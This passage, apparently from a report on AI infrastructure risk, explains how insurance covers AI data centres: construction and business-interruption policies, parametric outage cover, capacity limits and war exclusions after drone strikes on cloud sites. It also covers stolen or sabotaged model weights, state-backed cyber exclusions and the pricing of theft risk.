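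But the application's auditor may do little more than confirm that a report exists. The application's maker may also have no right to see the report from the data centre's landlord, because the maker's contract is with the cloud company. AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that suppliers' certificates do not show whether a particular use of AI is properly set up. It recommends better disclosure, shared audits of suppliers and a separate check of each application.

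Relying on the facility's report is probably still the best option for now, provided the companies also agree on a short list of controls at the boundary. For the retailer's agent, the list should specify who checks the weights each time the model loads, who clears an accelerator's memory between customers, who tells the maker when the agent moves to another building, and how quickly the maker must restore service elsewhere. The companies can put these points in a contract without waiting for a new standard. An auditor could test the weight check in an afternoon by changing one byte in a copy of the weights and confirming that the servers do not load it.

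## Insurance for physical damage and lost operating time

A good audit makes a fire or an outage less likely. To cover losses when one still happens, the owner of an AI data centre buys a series of insurance policies, from before construction begins until the site closes. Most of these policies pay only after physical damage, so they don't cover many of the outages that cost operators money.

### From construction to operation

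During construction, the main policies cover the unfinished building and the equipment on its way there. After the site opens, property and business interruption cover matter most, according to *Time to build* (2026), a study by Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers). The table gives common terms, but brokers negotiate most of them for large sites, so a particular policy may be better or worse.

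| Cover | What triggers payment | Usual wait | Limit | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction (builder's risk) | Physical damage to the unfinished building, materials or equipment | None, but the owner pays the first part of each loss | Often an estimate of the largest likely loss rather than the full cost | War, wear, the cost of correcting faulty work or design |
| Delay in start-up | Damage covered by the construction policy that postpones the opening | 30 to 90 days | Lost income for an agreed period, often 12 to 24 months | Late permits, parts or grid connections |
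| Property | Physical damage to the finished site | None, but the owner pays the first part of each loss | As for construction, with lower limits for some perils such as flood | War, wear, faulty design, often electronic data |
| Business interruption | Covered damage that stops operations | One to three days, sometimes longer | Lost income for as long as repairs should take | Outages without damage, often service credits |
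| Equipment breakdown | Sudden mechanical or electrical failure of a machine | About a day for lost income | Often a lower limit inside the property policy | Wear, software errors |
| Supplier and utility failure | Physical damage at a supplier's or utility's site | 12 hours to three days | Usually a small part of the property limit | Indirect suppliers, often overhead power lines |
| Cyber policy, outage part | An attack on computer systems, sometimes also an accidental failure | 12 hours or more | Separate and much smaller | War, physical damage, failure of the public grid |

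With delay cover, the cause of a delay matters more than its length. Suppose a site is due to open on 1 January and earn $3 million a day. If a fire in November postpones the opening by 120 days, the owner loses $360 million, and a policy with a 60-day waiting period pays for the remaining 60 days, or $180 million. If the opening is postponed by 120 days because a transformer arrives late, the owner loses the same amount but the policy pays nothing.

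Late transformers are a more typical problem than physical damage. Rosanes (2026), in *Data center developers face $74 million delay gap*, reports that most delays that cost developers money involve no physical damage and that few projects have closed the gap. Swiss Re Institute cites reports that nearly 40% of the data centres due in 2026 were at risk of finishing late, and lists permits and shortages of skilled workers and critical parts among the causes.

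A campus usually opens one hall at a time, so construction may continue beside a hall that already earns money. The policies have to state exactly when each hall moves from construction cover to property cover. The value at risk also rises sharply around this time. Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) estimates that construction can cost more than $20 billion at a single location, and that the chips and other technology can double that figure.

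When a working site is damaged, business interruption cover pays for income lost during the "period of restoration", the time that repairs should take. Wilde (2026) warns in *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims' Difficulty* that customers who move their work elsewhere may stay away after the repairs end. If repairs take four months and the main customer has signed a one-year contract with a competitor, the operator could lose that customer's fees for another eight months without cover. Operators can buy cover for a longer period, but only before the damage happens.

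Equipment breakdown insurance covers machines that fail without a fire or storm. If a transformer burns out or a chiller's motor seizes, the operator can claim for the repair and, usually, for lost income. The operator normally cannot claim if a technician switches off the chillers by mistake and nothing breaks.

Morgan Lewis' *The AI Data Center Boom* (2025) explains that "contingent" business interruption insurance covers losses from physical damage at a separate site, such as a supplier's or utility's, but that some policies exclude failures of power or communications. A claim can also depend on how the policy defines a supplier. For example, an explosion might cut a gas pipeline, forcing a power station to shut down and leaving a data centre without electricity. The power station is undamaged, and the pipeline company doesn't supply the data centre directly. McGuireWoods' *When Geopolitics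 Disrupts the Cloud* (2026) predicts disputes over how direct a supplier has to be.

An operator with both property and cyber insurance can still be uninsured for physical damage caused by a cyberattack. Wilde notes that many property policies broadly exclude cyberattacks, while cyber policies may not adequately cover physical damage. If a hacker stops the cooling pumps and the chips overheat, each insurer could argue that the other should pay. The operator needs to ensure that the wording of the two policies makes clear which one covers such damage.

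### Why outages without damage often go unpaid

Business interruption cover began as an addition to fire insurance, for owners who lost profits as well as buildings. Insurers have practical reasons to keep tying it to physical damage. An engineer can inspect burnt switchgear and estimate how long repairs should take, which limits the claim. If nothing is broken, the insurer has to work out from logs what happened and how soon a competent team would have restarted the data hall.

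Tying cover for lost operating time to physical damage suits factories better than data centres. Rosanes (2026) points out in *Data center business interruption exposure starts outside the building* that a physically undamaged facility can still lose days of operations. Software errors, staff mistakes and power cuts can stop a data hall without damaging anything in it.

Nobody appears to have measured how many outages fall into this gap. *What Data Center Fires Teach Us About Downtime Risk*, by Parametrix, which sells outage insurance, attributes 68% of critical outages at the three largest cloud providers in 2024 to human error and 5% to physical infrastructure, which includes fire, flood and power faults. Power faults caused a much larger share of outages in the Uptime Institute's survey of operators, probably because a cloud company can move work out of a building with a power fault before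 customers notice. Neither source shows how often a fault left damage that an insurer would accept, since a "power failure" can mean anything from a burnt-out battery to a tripped switch.

Some lawyers for policyholders want courts to read "damage" more broadly. If an operator shuts down to protect its equipment because water or grid power has run short, the law firm McGuireWoods recommends preserving the argument that loss of function can count as physical loss or damage. Many restaurants and shops made a similar argument about losing the use of their premises during the Covid-19 pandemic. Most US appeals courts that heard such cases rejected it, so an operator would be unwise to rely on it.

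The operator may be able to recover money from whoever caused the outage. Covington's *Data centers emerging risks and insurance coverage considerations* (2025) notes that a cooling contractor's professional liability policy may cover claims for economic harm. Such a policy pays only if the contractor was at fault, and only up to its limit, so a $10 million policy would leave at least $70 million of an $80 million loss uncovered.

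Customers may be able to claim for a cloud outage on their own cyber policies. According to the broker Brown & Brown, the claim may depend on whether the failed provider hosted the customer's own systems or only those of a company the customer relies on. A shop whose payment processor uses the failed cloud could therefore have weaker cover than the processor, even if the outage stops both from trading.

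### Non-damage and parametric cover

Non-damage cover pays for lost income when nothing insured has been physically damaged. The policy lists the events it covers, such as a failure of the public grid, and the operator must still prove how much it lost. Swiss Re Institute finds that insurers currently provide little capacity for this cover or for contingent business interruption, because one failure can lead many customers to claim at once.

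Parametric cover pays a pre-agreed sum when a measurement by a third party or an instrument, such as the strength of a tornado, passes an agreed threshold. Descartes Underwriting's *Parametric Tornado Insurance for Data Centers* describes cover of up to $80 million per contract, which pays if a tornado of the agreed strength crosses the insured area, whether or not it damages anything. The company's *How Parametric Flood Insurance Protected a Data Center in Northern Virginia* describes a policy that pays according to the water depth measured by sensors on the site.

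Other parametric policies are triggered by downtime itself. Insurance Journal's *How Cloud Downtime Insurance Became a Thing* (2022) attributes their appeal to the limits of cyber policies, which had waiting periods of 12 hours or more and covered only narrowly defined causes. Parametrix's policy has a one-hour waiting period, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Insuring the Cloud*.

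Parametric insurers can pay quickly because nobody has to calculate the loss. Howden's *Cloud Outage Insurance* adds that the policyholder must still sign a declaration of damage, and that the insurer compensates only customers with a financial loss. However, the payment may not match the loss, which insurers call basis risk. For example, a policy might pay nothing if a tornado misses the site but destroys its power lines, and could pay the full sum if a tornado crosses only the car park.

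Downtime is also harder to measure at a private training cluster than at a public cloud, which outsiders can monitor by sending it requests every few seconds. If an insurer relied on the operator's own logs, the operator would be deciding whether it had a claim, so the insurer would probably want its own meter in the data hall.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurance's $7 Trillion Question* suggests using parametric policies to fill gaps in standard cover or to pay the part of a loss that the owner would otherwise bear. That role is realistic because an $80 million contract would replace less than 27 days of income for a hall that earns $3 million a day.

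### An illustrative 60-hour outage

Suppose a hall earns $3 million a day, or $125,000 an hour, from customers who pay only for the hours they can use. A control fault on a distant part of the grid cuts off the electricity, and the hall has too little backup power to keep running. The fault damages no equipment at the hall or on the grid, but the hall stops for 60 hours and loses $7.5 million of income.

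Damage-based business interruption cover pays nothing. Non-damage cover with a 12-hour wait pays for the other 48 hours:

48 × $125,000 = $6 million

Parametric cover that pays $100,000 an hour after the first eight hours pays for 52:

52 × $100,000 = $5.2 million

The operator also owes service credits. Suppose its contracts give customers 10% of a normal month's fees if availability falls below 99%, which allows 7.2 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. Normal fees are $90 million a month, so the credits come to $9 million. The total loss is $16.5 million, and if the non-damage policy excludes credits, it pays just over a third of that.

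| Length of outage | Lost income | Service credits | Damage-based cover pays | Non-damage cover pays | Parametric cover pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 hours | $1.4 million | $9 million | $0 | $0 | $0.3 million |
| 28 hours | $3.5 million | $9 million | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| 60 hours | $7.5 million | $9 million | $0 | $6 million | $5.2 million |

In this example, the parametric policy pays more for outages between 8 and 28 hours, and the non-damage policy pays more for longer ones. Neither helps much with the loss from an 11-hour outage, which is mostly credits. For this operator, negotiating smaller credits for short outages might be worth more than buying either policy.

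Credits matter even more to a landlord that charges a fixed monthly rent. The tenant keeps paying rent during an outage, so the landlord's main loss is the credits, and a policy that excludes them could pay almost nothing. Swiss Re Institute reports that such exclusions are common, and Insurance Business' *SLA exposure is biggest operational risk for data centers* lists these promises to customers among the risks that conventional insurance addresses least.

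Insurance Journal argues that the size of service credits is fairly easy to forecast, but that insurers struggle to price cover for them because so many causes can interrupt a service. It recommends splitting a data centre's risks into modules, with separate cover for natural catastrophes, technology failures, cyberattacks and service credits, so that specialists could price the parts they understand. But insurers could dispute where each module's cover ends, and Swiss Re Institute favours common wording because complex sites can end up with disconnected policies.

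Contracts can cause the same trouble. A specialist at the claims firm Sedgwick warns that tenants' agreements and insurance programmes don't always assign losses the same way (Snape, 2026, *Are data center insurance policies keeping up with their contracts?*). A landlord might promise to compensate tenants for any power cut while its policy covers only those caused by fire. The landlord's lawyers and broker should compare the lease with the policy before anyone signs the lease.

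### How much cover a site can get

Until recently, a few insurers could cover a whole data centre. The average insured project is worth $3 billion, up from about $150 million five years earlier, according to Risk & Insurance's *Data Center Insurance Capacity Strained as Average Project Values Surge* (2026), which summarises a May report by the insurer Zurich North America.

The largest sites are far above that average. In *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* (2026), S&P Global Ratings expects insurable values of $10 billion to $30 billion at some sites for construction alone. In September, Swiss Re Institute put the replacement value of some campuses at up to $50 billion, including the chips.

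No single insurer will take on that much. In June 2026, *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers*, in Insurance Business, reported that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offered up to about $250 million for a single data-centre construction project. At that limit, $10 billion of cover would require about 40 insurers. S&P Global Ratings says that some large insurers now offer limits in the low billions.

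Brokers combine these sums in a tower of layers. For example, the owner might pay the first $50 million of any loss, a first group of insurers the next $450 million, and a second group the rest, up to a total loss of $2 billion. If a fire costs $1.2 billion, the owner pays $50 million, the first group $450 million and the second group $700 million. Within each layer, a lead insurer usually proposes the wording and price, and the others take shares. Wilde warns that a large claim can become a lawsuit with many parties if the policies have different wording.

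Some brokers have arranged groups of insurers in advance. Tarre (2026), in *Aon expands data centre insurance cover to USD $5 billion*, reports that the broker Aon raised the limit of its data-centre programme from $3.5 billion to $5 billion in July 2026. This limit applies to construction, delay, property damage and business interruption. There are separate limits of up to $1 billion for terrorism, $400 million for cyber and $500 million for cargo. The $5 billion limit would cover half the value of a $10 billion site or a sixth of a $30 billion one.

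Estimates of the insurance gap are consistent with that. In spring 2026, ENR's *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured* reported that traditional insurance left between a third and a half of project values uncovered. In November 2026, Rosanes put the gap at up to half of a large campus's value.

Even at these shares, a policy can cover a whole loss, because insurers usually set the limit by the probable maximum loss, an estimate of the worst damage that one plausible event could do. Suppose a campus has eight buildings worth $2.5 billion each, set far enough apart that a fire can't spread between them. One fire could destroy at most $2.5 billion of property, so a $5 billion limit would be ample, even though it is only a quarter of the campus's $20 billion value.

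Swiss Re points out that the loss could exceed an estimate based on one building, because a tornado can easily cross a campus and damage several separate buildings. If it wrecked three of the eight buildings, the owner would be $2.5 billion short. For this reason, lenders often ask for limits equal to the full construction cost, but insurers can supply only a fraction of that at competitive prices. Swiss Re Institute reports that recent projects have filled the gap with guarantees from their sponsors, including some from Meta, Google and Nvidia.

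The largest technology companies also insure themselves. Many use a captive, an insurer they own that collects premiums from the parent's businesses and pays their claims. S&P Global Ratings expects business interruption and damage to computing equipment to remain largely self-insured or partly insured. Unless a captive buys reinsurance, it doesn't bring in outside money, so a $5 billion fire would still cost its parent up to $5 billion.

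Cost is part of the reason hyperscalers self-insure. An S&P analyst describes investors' dismay at how much they pay for insurance before a site has earned anything, in Insurance Business' *Data centre boom leaves hyperscalers self insuring billions, S&P says*. Keeping the risk can be sensible for a company with huge profits, but it is much more dangerous for a company whose only asset is one data centre. Delpuech (2026), in *Viewpoint*, suggests that the gap in cover could limit how lenders finance large campuses.

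Insurers and analysts disagree about how long the gap will last. S&P Global Ratings expects it to persist. Swiss Re Institute considers these sites "fundamentally insurable" by private companies, with more layers, reinsurance and captives, and sees no need for governments to step in. Its parent company, Swiss Re, would sell much of that reinsurance, but also has more experience than most of building cover for large risks. Aon's increase in July supports the institute's view on physical damage, but there is much less evidence for its view on lost income.

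### When one event hits many sites

Insurers worry about accumulation, in which one event causes claims on many policies at once. Suppose an insurer covers ten data centres for $200 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a total loss in any year. The insurer's average cost is $20 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of all ten sites failing in the same year is practically zero. If all ten depend on the same piece of grid equipment and fail together, the average is still $20 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $2 billion.

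A grid failure can stop ten data centres within a second, while fires rarely start at ten sites on the same day. An insurer that covers lost operating time without physical damage therefore has to hold enough money for a year in which many sites claim at once. This makes the cover expensive or leads the insurer to offer less of it, which explains much of the shortage of non-damage cover.

Storm losses can also accumulate across nearby sites. According to Swiss Re Institute, Texas and Virginia have over 40% of current and planned US data-centre capacity, much of it in clusters with sites less than 20 miles apart. More than a quarter of US capacity may be in areas with at least three days of large hail a year, and about 40% in areas with at least three tornado days. These estimates include planned sites, some of which may never be built. San Jose (2026) reports in *Data center scale is maxing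 out US insurance limits* that construction in storm-prone states is worsening the shortage of insurance capacity.

An insurer may not know how much it has at risk on one site. Swiss Re says owners sometimes insure the building, the equipment and the power plant in separate programmes. An insurer that thinks it has $200 million at risk on each of three separate projects may learn only after a fire that all three were at the same address. Tenants' policies can add claims from the same fire.

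Insurers find it harder to track which sites share the same equipment than where the sites are. If a defect in one type of battery or cooling pump causes failures at sites in Texas, Ireland and Japan, geographical limits won't protect the insurer. It would need a list of the equipment models at every site it covers, but Swiss Re Institute finds that many companies have a poor understanding of what they depend on.

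### What underwriters look at

Underwriters with little claims history for new AI sites rely heavily on engineering data. The insurer FM studied 15 years of losses at traditional data centres. Swiss Re reports that fires made up 10.9% of these losses but 42.3% of the cost, so the average fire cost about six times as much as the average other loss. Liquids accounted for nearly 24% of the cost, including leaks from sprinklers, so equipment that limits fire damage can also cause losses.

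FM revised its guidance in January 2026. It now recommends stricter sprinkler protection and walls that resist fire for two hours instead of one, and it has added a section on liquid cooling. One reason for the changes is that designers have begun to put lithium-ion batteries inside server racks, which adds a source of ignition. The owner of a site built to the old guidance may therefore face questions at the next insurance renewal, even if nothing at the site has changed.

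Allianz Commercial lists power, cooling, batteries, fibre routes, testing and business continuity plans as parts of the same risk. Insurers don't publish a price for each finding, so the table gives a judgement of which terms the main findings are likely to affect.

| Evidence | What the underwriter learns | Terms it is likely to affect |
|---|---|---|
| Fire walls, distances between buildings, position of batteries | How far one fire could spread | Property limit and premium |
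| Roof design, outdoor equipment, local storm records | Likely damage from hail and wind | The owner's share of storm losses |
| Full-load tests of power and cooling | Whether backup equipment works | Waiting period for business interruption |
| Spare transformers and delivery times for new ones | How long repairs would take | Maximum period of lost income |
| Outage log and maintenance records | How often mistakes stop the site | Price of non-damage cover, or refusal to offer it |
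| Separation of control systems from the internet | Whether a hacker could reach pumps and power | Cyber limit and exclusions |

Evidence that an operator keeps spare parts can be very valuable. If a failed transformer takes 18 months to replace, but the operator has a spare that engineers can install in two weeks, the operator could lose two weeks of income instead of about 78. At $3 million a day, the difference is about $1.6 billion, far more than a transformer costs.

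A SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate helps mainly with the cyber policy. A property underwriter will want the insurer's own engineering survey and the results of tests done before the site opens. Second-hand generators and unfamiliar suppliers also deserve attention, and Swiss Re Institute advises underwriters to monitor sites more closely if they reuse old equipment. An operator that tells the insurer about such substitutes may pay a higher premium, but if it conceals them, the insurer may later refuse the claim.

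### War damage in the Gulf

Property policies usually exclude war, including attacks by a government's forces when no war has been declared. This exclusion began to matter in practice for cloud companies on 1 March 2026, when drones hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites after US and Israeli strikes on Iran. According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), the company confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure.

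AWS's statement, quoted in Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*, describes structural damage, loss of power and water damage from fighting the fires. Further strikes followed. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that AWS later expected repairs to take months.

The strikes were also a case of accumulation. AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the attacks impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain at the same time. A customer with a backup in a second UAE zone could therefore have lost both copies of its service.

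Amazon's financial loss is less certain than the physical damage. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*, drawing on Forbes, puts customer credits at about $150 million and says that insurance didn't cover the damage. To support the insurance claim, it quotes a specialist at the broker Gallagher, who said that policies typically exclude war. He was describing policies in general, and Amazon doesn't appear to have published its own, so it is unclear whether any insurer paid part of the loss.

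Under a typical policy, the exclusion would probably apply to much more than the direct hits. Water damage from sprinklers is normally insured, but here the strikes caused the fires. Business interruption cover would not pay out either, because it requires damage that the property policy covers. An insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, which might be difficult after an anonymous drone attack, but according to Abuwasel, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for these strikes.

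Separate terrorism cover, such as the $1 billion available through Aon, may not cover damage caused by a state's armed forces. Some insurers sell political violence policies that include war, but they can raise prices or stop offering new cover once fighting begins, so an operator near a possible conflict has to buy early. Its customers should check whether war releases the operator from paying service credits, and keep their backups in another country rather than in another zone of the same country.

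## Insurance for stolen or sabotaged models

Insurance mostly pays to repair or replace what policyholders have lost, so it is poorly suited to the theft of model weights. The developer can go on using a model after a thief copies its weights. The theft may also leave nothing for an insurer to inspect, whereas an engineer can examine the damage from a fire or a drone strike.

### What a stolen model is worth

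Suppose a developer spends $600 million training a model and expects it to earn $1 billion in profit over the next 18 months. Then someone copies the weights. An insurer could say that replacing them costs nothing, because the developer still has the file. The thief has saved the $600 million training cost, while the developer has lost some of its future advantage. How much it has lost depends on the thief. If a competitor uses the copy to take 30% of the profit, the developer loses $300 million, but if a foreign intelligence service keeps the copy for its own use, the developer may not lose any customers.

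Even the $300 million would be hard to prove, because customers also leave when a competitor trains a better model honestly, and an insurer could attribute the losses to that instead.

A developer may not learn for years that its model was stolen. The cyber insurer Beazley's standard terms, *Policy wording and guidance*, cover a breach only if the policyholder first discovers it during the policy period. If a thief copies a model in 2027 and the developer finds out in 2029, the developer has to claim on its 2029 policy, which may have narrower terms or be with a different insurer.

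When a model is stolen, people outside the company that developed it may suffer most of the harm. If the thief uses the model to attack hospitals, the developer's insurer pays the hospitals only if the developer is legally liable, and it is unclear whether a court would hold a developer liable for a criminal's use of a stolen model. Trout (2026) adds in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt an AI company, leaving victims or taxpayers to cover the remaining losses.

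Losses from sabotage are easier to value because the developer has to repeat work. If an attacker alters the training data on day 20 of a run and staff notice on day 80, 60 days of training must be repeated. On 50,000 accelerators rented at $2 an hour each, that costs $144 million, plus any income lost because the model is late.

### What existing policies would pay

The table gives a judgement of what typical policies would do. Many cyber policies include a liability part, which belongs in the last column.

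| Part of the loss | Cyber | Property | Crime | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators and lawyers | Usually pays | No | Rarely | Defence costs if someone sues |
| Ransom to keep the weights secret | Usually pays, if the insurer agrees first | No | Rarely | No |
| Lost future profit | No | No | No | Only through a claim against a company that held the weights |
| Retraining after sabotage | Open to dispute | No | No | Only through a similar claim |
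| Harm to outsiders | No | No | No | Only if the developer is liable |

Beazley's cyber insurance terms exclude lost profits and market share related to data, "including but not limited to trade secrets". They cover lost income only while an attack interrupts operations, which copying a file does not do. The law firm Drew Eckl & Farnham describes similar exclusions in many policies in *Coverage Issues Related to Remote Access Breaches*.

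Extortion is an odd exception. Beazley covers payments to stop someone from publicly disclosing data, so a developer could perhaps claim back a ransom it paid to keep its weights secret, but not the loss if the thief published them anyway.

After sabotage, Beazley pays reasonable costs to "replace, or restore" data, and a developer could argue that this includes retraining. Beazley would probably resist a $144 million claim, since its own examples involve restoring backups. It also defines data as material "subject to regular back-up procedures", so a checkpoint that nobody backs up might not count. *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020), by the broker BMS, is more generous and says that modern London cyber policies should cover the cost of recreating data. A developer should agree with its insurer on whether retraining is covered before a training run starts.

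Many property policies include a standard clause from the London market, the 2019 *Property Cyber and Data Endorsement* (LMA5400). If a fire destroys a storage drive, the clause covers a blank replacement and the cost of copying the data from a backup. It excludes the value of the data, even if nobody can recreate it. A developer whose only copy of a $600 million model burns could therefore recover just the price of a blank drive.

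**Crime policies** cover theft by employees and some kinds of fraud. Standard American forms cover money, securities and tangible property but not electronic data, so they might pay for a stolen drive but not for the model on it.

A developer that rents storage may have a claim against the storage company if its model is stolen. The liability form from Beazley (2021) covers claims against the policyholder over the theft of other people's information in its care. This is probably the most likely way for insurance money to reach a developer that has lost its competitive advantage, but the insurer owes no more than the storage company does, and cloud contracts usually cap that company's liability.

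Courts have also disagreed about insurance coverage for trade-secret claims. IPWatchdog's *Understanding Insurance Coverage for Intellectual Property Claims* (2019) describes a Massachusetts case in which a trade-secret exclusion defeated the claim, whether the policyholder or a third party had taken the secrets. *Trade Secret Disclosure Qualifies as a “Privacy Event” Under Professional Liability Policy* reports that in August 2025 a Delaware court found for a policyholder whose customer had accused it of misusing trade secrets. The two policies had different wording, so a storage company's lawyers need to check the wording of the company's own policy.

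### Exclusions for attacks by states

State-backed attackers are the most likely to want a leading model, and they are also the attackers that cyber insurers most want to exclude. Lloyd's, the London market in which groups of investors share large risks, worried that one state-backed attack could cause claims on thousands of policies. It therefore required all standalone cyber policies from 31 March 2023 to contain an exclusion for state-backed attacks, unless it agreed otherwise (Clifford Chance, *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion*, 2023).

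The requirement allowed narrow and broad versions. The broadest model clause, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), excludes every cyber operation by a state, and its definition of a cyber operation includes copying information. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's weights over a network, the developer could not claim even the cost of the investigation under this clause.

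According to Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023), insurers most often used a narrower clause, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*. In peacetime, it applies only if the attack does major harm to a state's essential services or to its "security or defence". If a foreign service quietly copies an ordinary chatbot, the exclusion probably doesn't apply, because essential services such as banks and hospitals keep working. The insurer has a stronger case for refusing to pay if the stolen model is more dangerous. If the model can design weapons or find flaws in military software, for example, the insurer could argue that the theft has harmed national security.

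The server's location also matters, because the narrower clause keeps peacetime cover for computers outside the harmed state. If spies copied an American developer's model from a server in Norway, the developer could still have cover even though the theft harmed the United States.

In *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), Lloyd's sorted the clauses into seven types and banned some of them.

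| Type | Treatment of state-backed attacks | Status for new insurance policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excludes all of them | Allowed |
| 2 | Excludes those in a war, and others that significantly impair a state | Allowed |
| 3 | As type 2, but keeps peacetime cover outside the impaired state | Allowed |
| 4 | As type 3, but also covers attacks in a war outside the warring states | Banned since January 2025 |
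| 5 | As type 2 or 3, but defines impairment by an armed response and broad damage to infrastructure | Allowed |
| 6 | Other wordings that Lloyd's temporarily exempted | Allowed until the exemption ends |
| 7 | No clause, or one that breaks the rules | Banned since July 2024 |

Type 5 looks best for a developer, since a secret theft would rarely provoke an armed response or damage infrastructure. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) also lists a variant of the narrower clause that restores some cover if an attack affects only one organisation, which would suit many thefts of weights. However, a clause can only preserve cover that the rest of the policy provides, and none of these types makes an insurer pay for lost advantage.

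Lloyd's has since made it easier to sell war cover separately. Its *Risk Codes Guidance and Mapping Notes* (2026) adds a category for 2027 to record policies that explicitly cover cyber war. Syndicates use these categories to record their business, so the addition doesn't show that anyone has sold such a policy.

### Proving who attacked

An insurer that relies on one of these exclusions normally has to prove that a state was responsible. Clifford Chance's lawyers expected this to cause more disputes than anything else in the Lloyd's rules. Under the narrower model clause, both sides must consider any "objectively reasonable evidence", which may include a formal accusation by the government of the country where the computers are. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) gives the insurer more freedom by letting it rely on a reasonable inference if the harmed state's government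 has not named an attacker.

Governments may have political reasons not to say who was behind an attack, as SecurityWeek's *Cyber Insurance* points out, and their best evidence may be secret. Theft of weights adds another difficulty, because the exclusion applies to operations by a state, at its direction or under its control. If a criminal gang steals a model on its own initiative and sells it to a state a month later, the exclusion probably doesn't apply, but an investigator might find the same traces as if the state had ordered the theft.

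A developer also has to be careful about blaming a foreign state for an attack. Doing so may bring government help and be less embarrassing than admitting to a breach by an amateur, but the insurer can then use the statement as a reason not to pay.

Older war exclusions may favour the policyholder. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia, courts in New Jersey held that a traditional war exclusion did not stop the drug company Merck from claiming on its property insurance. The law firm Kennedys argues in *What is Hostile or Warlike?* that the decision was wrong because the court read a requirement of "traditional" warfare into the exclusion. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* finds that many insurers outside Lloyd's still use wording close to a clause from before the Second World War. A developer with a choice of policies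 might do better with the old wording, though another court could agree with Kennedys.

### Physical damage caused by a cyberattack

Sabotage can also destroy equipment. Property policies used to be unclear about whether they covered physical damage from a cyberattack, but most now exclude it, according to *Cyber Property Damage* by the broker Lockton.

LMA5400 separates malicious acts from accidents, and pays only for fires and explosions that follow an accident. A stricter alternative, LMA5401, excludes both.

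| Event | LMA5400 | LMA5401 |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker stops the pumps and the chips overheat | No cover | No cover |
| A hacker overcharges the batteries and starts a fire | No cover | No cover |
| A faulty software update starts a fire | Covered | No cover |
| A faulty software update stops the pumps and the chips overheat without a fire | No cover | No cover |

The last row may surprise an operator because it involves no attack. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber Clauses* (2026) still lists both clauses, so an operator should check which one its policy contains.

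Under these exclusions, a property policy with a $5 billion limit may pay nothing if a hacker burns down a $2.5 billion hall. The $400 million cyber limit in Aon's data-centre programme would pay for less than a sixth of the hall, and only if the cyber policy covers physical damage.

BMS describes three ways to buy back some cover. A cyber policy can explicitly include physical damage, which costs more but is the most certain option. A write-back policy covers what the property exclusion removed, though it often has its own exclusions for accidents and lost data. Some cyber policies pay if the property insurer rejects a claim because of its cyber exclusion. This is cheaper, but the operator can't claim until the property insurer has rejected it, which could be a serious problem for a company with loan payments due.

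### Pricing a $1 billion layer

Suppose an insurer sells a $1 billion layer of cover that pays out in full if anyone steals a developer's best model. To price the cover, the insurer needs an estimate of the yearly probability of theft, and experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of 25.

| Yearly probability of theft | Expected loss a year | Chance of at least one theft in 10 years | Chance of no theft in 100 developer-years |
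|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $2 million | 2% | 82% |
| 1% | $10 million | 10% | 37% |
| 5% | $50 million | 40% | 0.6% |

The last column shows how slowly insurers would learn the theft rate from experience. Five developers would need 20 years to accumulate 100 developer-years. If none of them suffered a theft in that time, the insurer could almost rule out an annual rate of 5%, but it still couldn't tell 0.2% from 1%. If developers discover only half of all thefts, a 5% rate remains possible, because the chance of hearing about none in 100 developer-years would be 8%.

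The premium also has to pay for keeping the money available. If investors want 5% a year for setting aside the whole $1 billion, that adds $50 million and raises the premiums to at least $52 million, $60 million and $100 million. An insurer with many unrelated risks could set aside less.

An audit could narrow the range somewhat, mainly by testing how often attacks would succeed rather than how often they will come. Suppose skilled testers make 20 independent attempts to steal a dummy model and all of them fail. The insurer can then be 95% confident that similar attackers would succeed less than 14% of the time. If a serious attempt comes every two years, the yearly probability of theft could still be as high as 7%, or higher, since the real attackers may be better than the testers.

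Evidence that whole routes for theft are blocked is more useful, such as a measured limit on how fast data can leave the site and proof that staff notice a test transfer within a day. The insurer would also want to know how many copies of the weights exist, who can export them, and what share of servers pass remote attestation. Good results on all these might justify lowering the estimated chance of theft from 5% to 1%. Probably no audit could justify an estimate of 0.2% against a determined state.

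The audits that insurers usually ask for may not be enough. Kenneally (*Artificial Insurance*, 2025) compared 11 security controls that cyber insurers commonly require with 15 threats to AI and judged the controls inadequate against model theft. This conclusion rests on expert judgement rather than claims data, but it is consistent with the gaps in the general security standards.

In the example, moving from 5% to 1% cuts the premium by 40%. A broker quoted in *Data center cyber risk is running ahead of most policies* (Rosanes, 2026) said that security controls already change premiums by up to 35% between comparable data centres. The 35% figure is for ordinary cyber insurance, where insurers have far more claims to learn from.

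Trout is more optimistic that insurers can price risks without much data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000. This is a good reason not to dismiss insurers' judgement. But insurers of AI models also have to account for intelligent attackers looking for the weakest point, and a copied file is much easier to miss than a serious reactor accident.

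### Pools, backstops and agreed values

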